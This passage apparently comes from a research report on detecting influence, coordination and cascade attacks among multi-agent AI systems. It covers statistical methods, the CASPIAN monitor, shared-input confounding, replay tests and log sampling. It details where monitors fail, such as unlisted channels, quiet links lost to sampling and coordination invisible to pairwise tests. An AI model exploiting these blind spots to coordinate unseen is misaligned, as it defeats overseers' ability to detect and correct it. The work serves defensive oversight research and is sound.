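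Discarding about the first two thirds of each training run lowered the false-alarm rate to 3.05% in one game but only to 11.8% in the other. Shuffling within short blocks of time worked better, with rates of 5.25% and 5.50%. The test still detected 82.5% of the artificial links of a fixed strength that Papadopoulos and Psannis added to the first game. However, the false-alarm rate rose to 9.80% with four learners in a game instead of one, and the block method can miss influence that builds up slowly, because it treats a slow trend as drift.

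Language-model agents don't usually learn in this way while they work, but their behaviour probably also drifts as their context fills up, their memory stores grow and their workload changes over the day. An overseer who tests for influence without allowing for this drift could easily conclude that every agent influences every other.

### Measuring influence in text

Probabilities are harder to estimate for messages than for a choice between "buy" and "wait", because hardly any message occurs twice. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, solve this by using a language model to estimate them. The model scores how predictable one speaker's next message is given the whole conversation so far, then scores it again with access to a second speaker's earlier words blocked. The average difference, in bits per token, is the semantic transfer entropy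 from the second speaker to the first. This is a conditional form of transfer entropy, because everyone else's words remain available both times.

Goodall and colleagues tested the measure on 300 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. The persuader's influence averaged 1.70 bits per token, compared with 0.05 in the other direction, and was larger in 98% of conversations. However, a question makes its answer much easier to predict, so part of this gap may reflect who set the topic rather than who changed whose mind. Several persuasion tactics, such as telling a personal story, were associated with lower scores, though the researchers caution that this doesn't mean the tactics failed. The measure could help an overseer distinguish A→B from A→C, where C ignored the request, but it requires the text of the messages.

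### Event times and Hawkes processes

Some logs contain only who acted and when. A Hawkes process models such a record by giving every agent a rate of activity that rises after certain events and then falls back. *HawkesLLM* (2026) writes the rate for agent $i$ at time $s$ as

$$\lambda_i(s)=\mu_i+\sum_{j}\;\sum_{\tau_m<s,\;n_m=j}\phi_{j,i}(s-\tau_m),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the agent's background rate, and $\phi_{j,i}$ is how much an event by agent $j$ at time $\tau_m$ still raises agent $i$'s rate. A common choice is $\phi_{j,i}(u)=g_{ji}\,\beta e^{-\beta u}$. Here $g_{ji}$ is the average number of extra events by $i$ that one event by $j$ triggers, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the effect fades. The fitted $g$ values form an influence matrix.

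Suppose D changes its price 0.1 times an hour when left alone, with $g=0.5$ for the link E→D and $\beta=2$ per hour. Just after E changes its price, D's rate jumps to 1.1 an hour. An hour later it has fallen to about 0.24. On average, two price changes by E trigger one by D.

The usual form of the statistical model assumes a constant background rate, effects that add up, and events that can only increase later activity. The last assumption would fail in Anthropic's experiment where copies of an AI model killed each other's processes, since an agent becomes less active when its process dies. If all the agents get busy at nine every morning, their shared schedule may also appear as influence in the statistical model's results.

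There is little evidence that Hawkes models recover real influence between AI agents. *HawkesLLM* uses the fitted values to weight earlier events in the prompts of a text simulation, which doesn't test whether the links are right. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), a study of reply times on Moltbook, borrows the idea that recent activity prompts more activity but makes no claim that a Hawkes process generated the data.

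### Inference from cascades

When many items, such as phrases, file names or copied bugs, spread through a group of agents, the order in which agents pick them up gives clues about who gets them from whom. *Inferring Networks of Diffusion and Influence* (Gomez-Rodriguez, Leskovec and Krause, 2010) introduced NetInf, which infers these links from a set of cascades, each a list of the times at which agents first used one item.

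NetInf assumes that each agent gets an item from exactly one other, that the network doesn't change, and that short delays are more likely than long ones. In the simplest version, the weight for agent $u$ passing an item to agent $v$ is

$$P(u\to v)\propto e^{-(t_v-t_u)/\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the typical delay. Suppose a new phrase appears in B's text at 9:00, in C's at 10:00 and in D's at 11:00, and $\alpha$ is one hour. D could have got it from C, with weight $e^{-1}$ or 0.37, or from B, with weight $e^{-2}$ or 0.14. This cascade favours C→D. But if D also picks up phrases from B that C never uses, those cascades favour B→D, and only many cascades together can settle the matter.

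The algorithm starts with no links and assumes that every adopter got the item in some other way, which has a small probability $\varepsilon$. It then repeatedly adds the link that most increases the likelihood of all the cascades, counting only the most likely source of each adoption. Finding the best graph is computationally infeasible, but this step-by-step search always achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement for the same number of links.

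NetInf recovered over 90% of the links in simulated networks of 1,024 nodes. Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that it needs two to four transmissions per link, but their results table suggests it needs more. The simulations in that table that reached about 90% used between 6 and 20 transmissions per link, depending on the network's shape.

NetInf was much less accurate on real data. The researchers tried to recover 4,000 hyperlink connections between 500 sites from a year of news articles and blog posts. At the break-even point, where precision equals recall, both were 0.44 when NetInf had the times of posts that linked to each other. They were 0.28 when it had only the times at which sites first used a phrase, which means 72% of the reported links were wrong. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because hyperlinks are only a rough guide to who influenced whom. The search reached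 at least 84% of the best possible score on real data, so the errors probably came mostly from the assumptions about how items spread.

NetInf and Hawkes models use the same kind of record, but *A Novel Approach to Participant-Level Influence Calculation in Viral Cascades* (2023) points out that NetInf outputs a network rather than a measure of each participant's influence. NetInf's $\varepsilon$ term can account for some of the matching phrases that copies of one model produce without communicating.

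### How the data needed grows with the number of agents

The table compares the marketplace's six agents with a population of 1,000. It assumes five past steps for Granger causality, two possible actions and one past step for transfer entropy, and an average of three real incoming links per agent for NetInf.

| Method | What the overseer must estimate or collect | 6 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
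| Granger causality, all agents together | coefficients per agent, with more time steps than coefficients | 30 | 5,000 |
| Transfer entropy, pair by pair | ordered pairs to test | 30 | 999,000 |
| Transfer entropy, conditional on everyone | combinations of actions to count | 128 | about $10^{301}$ |
| Hawkes process | background rates and link strengths | 42 | 1,001,000 |
| NetInf | observed transmissions, at 2 to 20 per real link | 36 to 360 | 6,000 to 60,000 |

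Pair-by-pair testing needs only a moderately longer record for many agents than for a single pair. Suppose B copies A only 55% of the time, which carries about 0.007 bits. To have an 80% chance of detecting this link with a 5% false-alarm rate, an overseer testing only that pair needs roughly 1,000 steps. With 1,000 agents, the overseer can tighten the threshold until chance produces only about one false link in total. Detecting the same link then takes roughly 3,600 steps, less than four times as many.

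The main obstacle is conditioning on the other agents, which is needed to remove indirect links. Conditioning on 998 other agents is not possible without further assumptions, so practical methods either assume that most links are absent or condition on only a few agents. Both choices rely on knowing something about the graph beforehand.

### CASPIAN, an alarm built on influence estimates

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to teams of language-model agents. It monitors for cascade attacks, in which a malicious instruction or an error enters at one agent and spreads through the rest. It updates its estimates after every turn without further calls to a language model, and adds less than 1% to the running time.

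An adapter first parses the logs into events in four channels: messages, memory, tools and execution. It counts every agent able to see a group message as a recipient. For the first three channels, CASPIAN turns the content of each event into a vector that represents its meaning, along with details such as the tool's name. The execution channel holds runtime figures such as tokens used, delays and errors.

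For every channel, CASPIAN also keeps a running average of each target's past behaviour, which gives more weight to recent turns. The influence score from agent $i$ to agent $j$ in channel $c$ is

$$a_{ij}^{(c)}(t)=I\big(u_{i\to j}^{(c)}(t)\,;\,v_{i\to j}^{(c)}(t)\,\big|\,h_j^{(c)}(t-1)\big).$$

$I$ is mutual information, $u$ the source's activity, $v$ the target's behaviour in the same turn, and $h$ the target's history up to the previous turn. In effect, CASPIAN predicts the target's behaviour from its own past and measures how well the source's activity explains the rest. It uses a version of the normal-distribution shortcut for speed. Venkatesh and colleagues call the score a conditional transfer entropy, but it conditions only on the target's own history, not on other agents, so an agent that drives two others can still make those two appear linked.

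The scores fill one influence matrix per channel, and CASPIAN combines the four matrices. It then divides each entry by the square root of the product of the sender's total outgoing influence and the receiver's total incoming influence, so that busy agents don't dominate.

The alarm uses the two largest singular values of this matrix, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which measure the strength of its two strongest patterns of flow. If one agent influences all the others and nobody else influences anyone, $\lambda_2$ is 0. Venkatesh and colleagues argue that in a cascade the second pattern catches up with the first, so that influence persists instead of dying out. CASPIAN goes on watch when $\lambda_1+\lambda_2$ grows, $\lambda_1$ itself grows, and the ratio $R=\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ rises. It raises the alarm at once if two further checks pass:

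- either $R$ has changed abruptly or influence has spread across several channels;
- some path through the graph has no weak link.

Otherwise it waits $1/(1-R)$ turns, rounded up, and raises the alarm if the watch conditions held for at least half of those turns and the first check passed at least once.

The published formulas don't fully define this alarm. If the scaling uses the matrix's row and column sums, it fixes $\lambda_1$ at almost exactly 1, so $\lambda_1$ can hardly grow. The test for an abrupt change in $R$ passes whenever $R$ rises. The weak-link test also always passes if a single link counts as a path, because the strongest link is never weaker than the weighted average it has to match. Yet removing the weak-link test changed the reported results, so the code presumably applies different rules from the paper. Anyone rebuilding CASPIAN would need to check the code.

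After an alarm, CASPIAN identifies an origin, an amplifier and a bridge. The origin is the agent with the most outgoing influence when the watch began. The amplifier has the highest ratio of outgoing to incoming influence between then and the alarm. The bridge has the highest product of outgoing and incoming influence, since it both receives and passes on a lot. An agent that sends a great deal and receives almost nothing could easily be labelled both origin and amplifier.

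Venkatesh and colleagues tested CASPIAN on 727 scenarios, 558 with an attack and 169 without. They ran each scenario in four frameworks for building agent teams, which gave 2,908 traces. The ranges below cover two benchmarks and, for AUROC, three types of attack. The accuracy figures cover only successful attacks.

| Framework | AUROC | Origin correct | Amplifier correct | Bridge correct | All three correct |
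|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 0.92–0.96 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.78–0.81 | 0.71–0.73 | 0.46–0.51 |
| CrewAI | 0.90–0.95 | 0.79 | 0.72–0.76 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.41–0.44 |
| MetaGPT | 0.87–0.91 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| LLM Debate | 0.86–0.89 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.69–0.72 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.33–0.36 |

Bridges are harder to identify than origins because an agent in a central position handles a lot of traffic whether or not it spreads the attack. An overseer who used the output to decide which agents to shut down would identify all three correctly in about half the cases at best.

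The paper's figures for LLM Debate are inconsistent. CASPIAN's AUROC is 0.915 in the comparison with other detectors but 0.875 in the comparison of language models, for what appears to be the same setup. The detailed results range from 0.858 to 0.894, so they cannot average 0.915. The share of attacks caught at a 5% false-alarm rate is also inconsistent, at 0.842 in the comparison with other detectors but between 0.718 and 0.761 in the detailed results. The lower figures seem safer. Even at 0.875, CASPIAN beats the best competing detector on LLM Debate, which scored 0.802.

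These AUROC figures measure the strongest signal in a whole trace, not the alarm. The alarm went off within five turns of the attack in 63% to 83% of cases, depending on the framework and attack, but Venkatesh and colleagues don't report how often it went off in harmless runs, which an overseer would need to know before relying on it.

Restricting the data to one channel, messages, lowered the average AUROC from 0.906 to 0.806 and the share of attacks caught at a 5% false-alarm rate from 79% to 61%. Adding memory and tool data, but not execution data, raised them to 0.883 and 75%. Conditioning on the target's history mattered about as much as the extra channels, since plain mutual information, which lacks that conditioning, scored 0.797.

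CASPIAN can score only the links on its prior map, a list someone has to make beforehand of which agents can influence which others. It discards any event between a pair that isn't on the list, and a listed pair gains no new evidence in a turn without a logged event from one agent to the other. The map keeps the number of scores manageable, but in the marketplace it would exclude F→E, because nobody knew that the scratch folder connected them. Even if E's prices followed F's timetable perfectly, the matrix would have no entry for the pair. CASPIAN therefore estimates how much known contacts matter, and an overseer who suspects an unknown channel would have to test the pairs that the map leaves out.

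### Coordination in a group that never communicates

Pairwise measures can miss coordination. Suppose A and B act at random, and C buys exactly when their last actions differed. A's last action alone doesn't help predict what C will do, and neither does B's, so the transfer entropy from each to C is 0. The two actions together predict C perfectly. Information that several sources provide only together is called synergy.

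In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeded if the guesses added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, didn't know how many others there were, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond to "too high" in the same way, the total overshoots in the other direction, so they do better by taking different roles. Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which every agent had a persona, and 200 in which the agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might do.

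One of his measures tests whether the group's total error $V$ predicts its own next value better than the individual guesses $X_k$ do:

$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k}I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}).$$

A positive $S$ suggests that the group has structure beyond its separate members. Another measure estimates, for every pair of agents, how much of their joint future depends on the combination of their current guesses.

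Agents that only follow the same feedback can also produce positive values, so Riedl built several baselines without coordination. One swaps guesses between agents within a round, which removes any stable roles. Another shuffles blocks of time. The most demanding baseline replaces the agents with simple programs that each search for the number by repeatedly halving the range, and subtracts any structure those programs produce.

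About 32% of the groups showed significant synergy on the pairwise measure. On $S$, only about 3.5% were significant at the usual 5% level, fewer than expected by chance alone, although a test that pooled all 600 groups was highly significant. $S$ may therefore detect a tendency across hundreds of groups, but it is little use to an overseer judging a single group.

The choice of baseline also changed which groups appeared to coordinate. Riedl ran a check that sorted guesses into three levels instead of two. When he removed steady trends over time from the pairwise measure, the plain and persona groups showed synergy, but the groups told to think about others did not. When he subtracted the simple programs' behaviour instead, only the groups told to think about others showed synergy. Riedl trusts the second result more because its baseline is closer to what agents would do without coordinating.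 He attributes the conflict to sparse data. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the three conditions, so they don't show which result is right.

Each game ends when the group succeeds, so the data series were short, and about 23% of groups finished before round ten. Riedl therefore reduced each guess to two or three levels and worked mainly with pairs. He acknowledges that analysing pairs will miss coordination that involves more agents at once. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, while 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs and over 166 million groups of three.

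## Telling influence from shared causes

One agent's past actions can help predict another's next action even if the two have never exchanged anything, because a shared cause may influence both. Statisticians call this confounding. Among AI agents, the shared cause could be a common model, prompt, data feed or schedule. A longer record reduces errors from chance, but it makes a false link from a shared cause look more certain.

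### A hidden source

Suppose there are two agents, A and B, and a source, C, none of them connected with the marketplace. At each step, C chooses "buy" or "wait" at random. A copies C's choice one step later and B copies it two steps later, each correctly 90% of the time. A and B never see each other.

A's latest action and B's next one are copies of the same choice by C. They match if both copies are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. B's own past doesn't help to predict B, because C's choices are independent of each other. The transfer entropy is therefore

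$$T_{A\to B}=1-H(0.18)\approx 0.32\text{ bits}.$$

From B to A it is 0, because A's next action copies a choice by C that hasn't reached B yet. An overseer would see a clear one-way link from A to B, but the direction only reflects that A hears from C first.

No amount of data on A and B alone would correct this mistake. If B copied A directly and got it right 82% of the time, the record of the two agents would have exactly the same statistics. The overseer needs a record of C, and the false link disappears only if that record is accurate and the overseer uses the right delay:

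| What the overseer takes into account | Transfer entropy from A to B |
|---|---|
| nothing about C | 0.32 bits |
| C's latest choice, which neither agent has copied yet | 0.32 bits |
| the choice both agents copied, from a log that is wrong 10% of the time | 0.09 bits |
| the choice both agents copied, from an exact log | 0 |

The remaining 0.09 bits in the third row would easily pass a significance test on 1,000 steps.

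### When similar agents link up

Social scientists face the same problem when they study contagion between people. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes two forms of it. Two people with a social tie often share an environment that affects them both, as A and B share a common source. They may also have formed the tie because they were already similar, which is called homophily.

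Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that observation alone generally can't distinguish homophily from influence. Suppose each person has a hidden trait, such as a taste for risk, that affects both their behaviour and their choice of friends. Joey's past behaviour is a clue to Joey's trait. If Ian and Joey are friends, Joey's trait is a clue to Ian's, which affects what Ian does next. Joey's past behaviour therefore helps predict Ian's future behaviour even if neither influences the other. Controlling for Ian's own past behaviour doesn't fix this, because it only partly reveals his trait.

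The two researchers also simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. Each person had a hidden trait, named one friend who was likely to have a similar trait, and behaved according to their own trait. The estimated effect of a friend's behaviour should have been positive about as often as negative, but it was negative in 4,010 of 5,000 simulations.

Earlier researchers had proposed a check based on one-way friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, and Joey predicts Ian better than Ian predicts Joey, influence seems the natural explanation. In the simulations, this asymmetry appeared about 77% of the time. People preferred to name friends with average traits, so the people named differed systematically from those who named them.

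The effects of influence can also look like those of a fixed trait. In a second simulation, people chose between two options at random and then repeatedly copied random neighbours. Because similar people were neighbours, one option became associated with one type of person, and the association sometimes reversed later. If agents running on two different models mostly communicate with agents on the same model, an overseer could mistake a habit that spread by copying for a property of the model.

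Shalizi and Thomas say influence can be separated from similarity if the researcher can observe every trait that affects behaviour, or every trait that affects who links to whom. This is rarely possible with people. A developer of AI agents is in a better position, since it knows each agent's model, prompt and tools and often decides which agents can talk. If it pairs agents at random, similarity can't explain the pairs. On a site like Moltbook, agents choose which posts to answer, so similarity can again explain who interacts with whom.

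### Copies of one model

Two copies of a model with the same prompt have the same habits, but they usually need a shared input as well to change their behaviour at the same moment.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, show that a shared input can align the choices of agents that can't communicate. In groups of four, each agent chose whether to participate, and the group did best if a third of its members did. The prompt also contained an identifier, a random 32-digit code irrelevant to the task. When each agent had its own identifier, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash performed about as well as agents choosing independently. When all four had the same one, 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with the 19% and 22% expected from independent choices at the same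 participation rates.

The agents mostly behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and took part when it fell in the lowest third of its range. Without an identifier, GPT-6 Sol's groups were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected by chance, so a shared model and prompt did not explain the effect. Even when the agents were told to choose at random and independently of the others, 61% and 69% of groups were unanimous.

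Using models from different companies might not prevent agents from responding alike to a shared input. In an exploratory comparison, GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models gave the same answer to the same identifier in 91% to 95% of cases, against 53% expected by chance. An overseer accounting for shared causes would therefore have to consider even a code in a header. Trace identifiers, which help overseers link logs, are shared codes and could also produce matching answers if agents can read them.

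When models answer ordinary questions, their shared input is the question itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random picks. Agreement was only about 2 percentage points higher on these questions when the models had the same maker, and about 7 points higher on a second set of questions with 349 models. More accurate models made more similar errors, regardless of who built them.

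Later measurements also show that different models tend to make similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

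Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models should make the same error without communicating. If they make it with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both make it with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

In one of their tests, which read the models' activations, the correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. Suppose each of two agents makes a certain mistake 10% of the time. Independent agents would both make it 1% of the time. At the correlations above, two agents from the same family would both make it 4.2% of the time, and two from different families 3.3%. An overseer who used 1% as the baseline would wrongly attribute about three quarters of the shared mistakes by the same-family pair to influence.

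### Remedies that need no experiment

Shuffled-time baselines don't solve this problem. In the hidden-source example, shuffling A's actions breaks their connection to C as well as to B. The shuffled data therefore give a transfer entropy near 0, which makes the 0.32 bits measured in the original data look highly significant. Riedl used a gentler version that shifts agents' records in time relative to each other. This preserves the patterns over time within each agent's record, but it would produce the same false link here.

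A better shuffle keeps the shared cause in place. If the overseer swaps A's actions only between steps where C made the same choice, the shuffled data also give about 0.32 bits, so the test correctly reports no link.

Controlling for a shared cause again depends on measuring it well. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average. To see whether difficult items explained this, he shuffled each model's errors only among items of similar difficulty, measured by disagreement among 100 human annotators. The average correlation fell to 0.06, and none of 10,000 shuffles reached 0.39.

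The nine models never exchanged a message, so an overseer who used this as a test for communication would have raised a false alarm with near certainty. Human disagreement evidently captures little of what makes models err together. By a standard formula, $k$ agents with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ carry as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. Here that is 2.2, so nine agents doing the same thing are not nine separate pieces of evidence.

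An overseer can account for shared causes without listing them by running a matched group that cannot communicate. This group has the same agents, prompts, inputs and tools, but no communication channel. Any similarities that remain in the agents' behavior come from shared causes. In the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, the condition with private stores provided this baseline and produced zero joint successes.

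The baseline is rarely zero outside such experiments. In Anthropic's experiment where 18 of 30 agents gave a branch the same name, two agents picked at random would both have chosen that name 35% of the time. An overseer would need many groups with the channel and many without it to tell whether communication had raised such a rate. Removing the channel can also change other behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's agents used a private store more than a shared one (6.2 operations per agent against 5.0 in the original setup) because they kept looking for a value that never arrived. A difference between the groups shows that the channel mattered, but not which agents used it. An overseer may also be unable to create an isolated copy of a population that is already running.

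The third remedy is to include the shared inputs in the calculation, as with C. The list of inputs has to be complete and correctly timed, and it has to leave out anything the agents can use as a channel. D and E in the marketplace both read the public price board. If the overseer controls for everything on the board, D's price adds nothing to the prediction of E's, and the real link D→E disappears from the inferred graph. It is safer to control only for inputs that the suspected agents could not have changed.

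The overseer can also look at behaviour that a model would be unlikely to produce by itself. In June 2026, agents in OpenAI's tests used a small public wiki to help each other with questions. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, compared pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a task. They modelled the probability that an agent writes form $X$ as

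$$P(X)=\mu_X+(1-\mu_X-\mu_Y)\,\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of $X$ among the examples already on the page, and $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ are the rates at which agents write each form out of habit. The two habit rates added up to 0.09 on average for names coined on the wiki, and to 0.28 for typographic choices such as "CONFIRMED" in capitals. A matching coined name is therefore better evidence of copying than matching capitals. It isn't conclusive, because agents that had seen only "#4" on a page still wrote "R4" 5% of the time. Agents on the same page also tended to have related tasks, and nobody logged what they read.

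### Changing one thing and rerunning

An intervention can distinguish copying from a shared cause even when no record of the agents' actions can. Suppose the overseer of A and B sets A's actions by tossing a coin. If both agents were copying C, B will keep copying C and match A only half the time. If B was copying A, it will still match A 82% of the time.

For language-model agents, the overseer can restore a logged run to just before a message, change or delete the message, and let the agents continue. The overseer repeats this many times and compares the outcomes with those of an equal number of reruns with the message unchanged. In the marketplace, C's listings would be just as long without A's request, so A→C would fail the test. B would presumably research something else without the product list, so A→B would pass.

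*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies this idea to the steps of one agent's run, though the same method could be applied to messages between agents. The tool has the model redo one step, lets the run continue, and measures how often the bad outcome recurs. Redoing a step means redoing everything after it, so a harmless early step can appear to matter because the decisive later step may turn out differently. Shah's rule is to blame the latest step whose repetition still clearly changes the outcome. The rule correctly identified the decisive middle step in an artificial three-step run.

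The rule can mislead when two steps cause a failure together. In Shah's second artificial case, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, and a third step was irrelevant. His figures imply that each of the two goes wrong 30% of the time when repeated. Redoing the first, and therefore also the second, lowers the chance of failure from 100% to 9%, an effect of 0.91. Redoing only the second lowers it to 30%, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, more than the 1 that would explain the failure completely.

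Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit, avoid this double counting. The calculation starts with every step free to vary, fixes the steps one at a time at what actually happened, and records how much each one raises the chance of failure. Fixing the first step raises that chance from 9% to 30% if the second is still free, and from 30% to 100% if the second is already fixed. The first step's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.21 and 0.70, which is 0.455. By symmetry, the second step gets the same value. Shah's tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the third, for a total of 0.909 against an exact value of 0.91. He validated the tool only on artificial cases, so these results show that the calculation works but not that it finds the causes of real failures.

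Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, tested observed links by intervening on logs from real agent systems. The nodes in their graph are types of error instead of agents, so a link might run from formatting errors to lost context. They first looked for pairs in which one type tended to come earlier and the other was more likely when it had occurred. For the best candidates, a language model repaired the first error, and the agent's reasoning continued from there with all tool outputs held at their recorded values. They counted a link as validated if the second error then became sufficiently less common.

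Hou and colleagues gave language models a graph that combined the validated links with strong but untested correlations, and asked them to find errors in logs. On one benchmark, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 33.5% to 42.1% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 37.1% to 30.3%. Of five open-weight models on that benchmark, four did better with the combined graph than with 12 random links, and four did better with it than with the validated links alone. Untested correlations can evidently improve detection, so an overseer can't infer from a graph's usefulness in finding problems that its links are causal. Hou and colleagues recommend using only the validated links to explain failures and choose repairs.

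### Agreement that comes from the model

When a group of agents reaches a consensus, they may have persuaded each other, or they may all have drifted towards what their model would have answered anyway. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) tests for this by starting groups at different average opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 and measuring the slope of the final average against the initial one. A slope near 1 means the agents averaged each other's views, while a slope near 0 means the group ended in the same place wherever it began, so the answer came from the model.

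When asked what percentage of the Earth's surface is water (about 71%), groups of Qwen agents ended near 71 whether they began at 15 or 90, while groups of DeepSeek agents stayed near their starting average. On debatable topics such as remote work, groups of all four models that Yang tested ended close to where averaging would have put them. But on the claim that vaccines are harmful, Claude's groups ended 28 points below that level and GPT-5.5's ended 27 points below it.

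Yang also measured pairwise influence directly, by changing the number a neighbour gave as its opinion and recording how far the agent's own answer moved. When the neighbour's number rose by 10 points, DeepSeek's answer rose by 4.3 points and Claude's by 1.5. A number not attributed to any neighbour had about the same effect, so the measure reflects how agents respond to evidence in general.

| Model | Movement per point of change by one neighbour | Slope on the water question | Final spread of opinion in groups of six |
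|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 1.01 | 59 to 76 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.00 | 59 to 76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 1.01 | 59 to 76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 3.0 |

The last column comes from free-text discussions and reverses the order the first column would suggest. The two models that moved least in response to one neighbour were the only ones whose groups converged. A separate measure of how strongly an agent responds to a whole group's arguments predicted convergence much better. Across 16 models, its correlation with the final spread was −0.70. An overseer who tests links one pair at a time can therefore measure each link correctly and still mispredict how the group will behave.

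### Where replay fails

Replay takes a lot of computation because agents behave randomly. Shah notes that hosted models can answer the same input differently even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, so one changed outcome proves little. If deleting a message lowers the chance of a bad outcome from 90% to 50%, about 20 reruns with the message and 20 without will usually reveal the effect. If it lowers the chance from 50% to 40%, the overseer needs nearly 400 of each. Testing 200 messages for an effect that small would take close to 160,000 reruns, because each message needs its own two sets. Shapley values take even more computation because 20 messages have over a million possible combinations, so in practice the tool has to sample them.

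Deleting messages one at a time also misses the influence of duplicate messages. If two agents send E the same timetable, removing either copy alone changes nothing, so neither link appears to have an effect. Only removing both copies reveals the influence, which is another reason to test combinations.

An overseer also can't repeat actions outside the system, such as a payment or an email to a customer, hundreds of times, and Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. Simulated tools avoid these side effects, but they have to respond sensibly to actions that no agent took in the original run. Hou and colleagues held tool outputs fixed, which is simpler but removes any influence that passes through a tool. If the overseer changed F's timetable but E still received the folder's recorded contents, E would read the old timetable and the link F→E would appear to have no effect.

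Finally, the overseer may not control every agent. Suppose it runs D, and another company runs E. It can still test E→D by replaying D with a different price for E on the board. To test D→E, it would have to change D's real prices at random times and watch whether E follows, and real customers would pay those prices during the test. If other companies run both E and F, it can't test F→E and has to rely on observation.

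## Missing agents and missing messages

An overseer who relies on observation rarely observes every agent. Operators save money by keeping only a sample of their logs, other companies keep theirs private, and crashes destroy records. The data on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face are also incomplete. The overseer can calculate how the gaps affect the graph if records go missing at random, but the errors are much harder to correct if the losses are systematic.

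### Random loss

Suppose the overseer logs each agent with probability $q$, independently of the others, and can confirm a link only when it has both agents' logs. A link then remains in the graph with probability $q^2$, and a triangle (three agents all linked to each other) remains with probability $q^3$. If the overseer logs each agent with probability 30%, an average of 9% of links and 2.7% of triangles remain. In the marketplace, the overseer would have a 2.7% chance of logging all three of D, E and F.

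The loss is much smaller if every record names both parties. The overseer then misses a link only if it logs neither agent, so it sees $1-(1-q)^2$ of the links, or 51%. It sees all three sides of a triangle if it logs at least two of the three agents, which happens 22% of the time.

Operators can also sample messages instead of agents. If the log keeps each message with probability $r$, a pair that exchanges $m$ messages appears in the graph with probability

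$$1-(1-r)^m.$$

When $r$ is 0.3, the overseer has a 30% chance of seeing a pair that exchanges one message and a 97% chance of seeing a pair that exchanges ten.

| What the overseer logs | Pair with one message | Pair with ten messages | Triangle of one-message pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of agents, both ends needed | 9% | 9% | 2.7% |
| 30% of agents, one end enough | 51% | 51% | 22% |
| 30% of messages | 30% | 97% | 2.7% |

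Sampling messages therefore removes quiet links first. If 1,000 pairs exchange one message each and another 1,000 exchange ten, the log will show about 300 of the quiet pairs and 972 of the busy ones. Quiet pairs make up half of the real graph but only 24% of the inferred one. This is a serious problem for an overseer looking for a link like F→E, where one file a week is enough to keep prices high.

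Randomly sampling log records affects chains of requests most. If the log keeps each record independently with probability 0.3, it keeps all the records in a five-record chain 0.24% of the time. An operator can avoid this by using the trace identifier to decide once per chain whether to keep all of its records or none. This uses the same amount of storage but keeps 30% of chains complete.

The two kinds of sampling also distort the shape of the graph differently. The clustering coefficient measures how often two contacts of the same agent are also in contact with each other. It equals three times the number of triangles divided by the number of two-link paths. Triangles and two-link paths each involve three agents, so losing agents at random removes both at the same rate and leaves the coefficient about the same. But if each link survives with probability $p$, a fraction $p^3$ of the triangles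 and $p^2$ of the paths remain, so the coefficient shrinks by a factor of $p$. If 30% of its links survived, a tightly knit group with a coefficient of 0.6 would appear to have one of 0.18.

An overseer who knows the sampling rate can estimate the total number of links. If it logs 30% of agents, can detect a link only when both agents are logged, and sees 45 links, there are probably about 500. But this estimate doesn't show which agents the other 455 connect.

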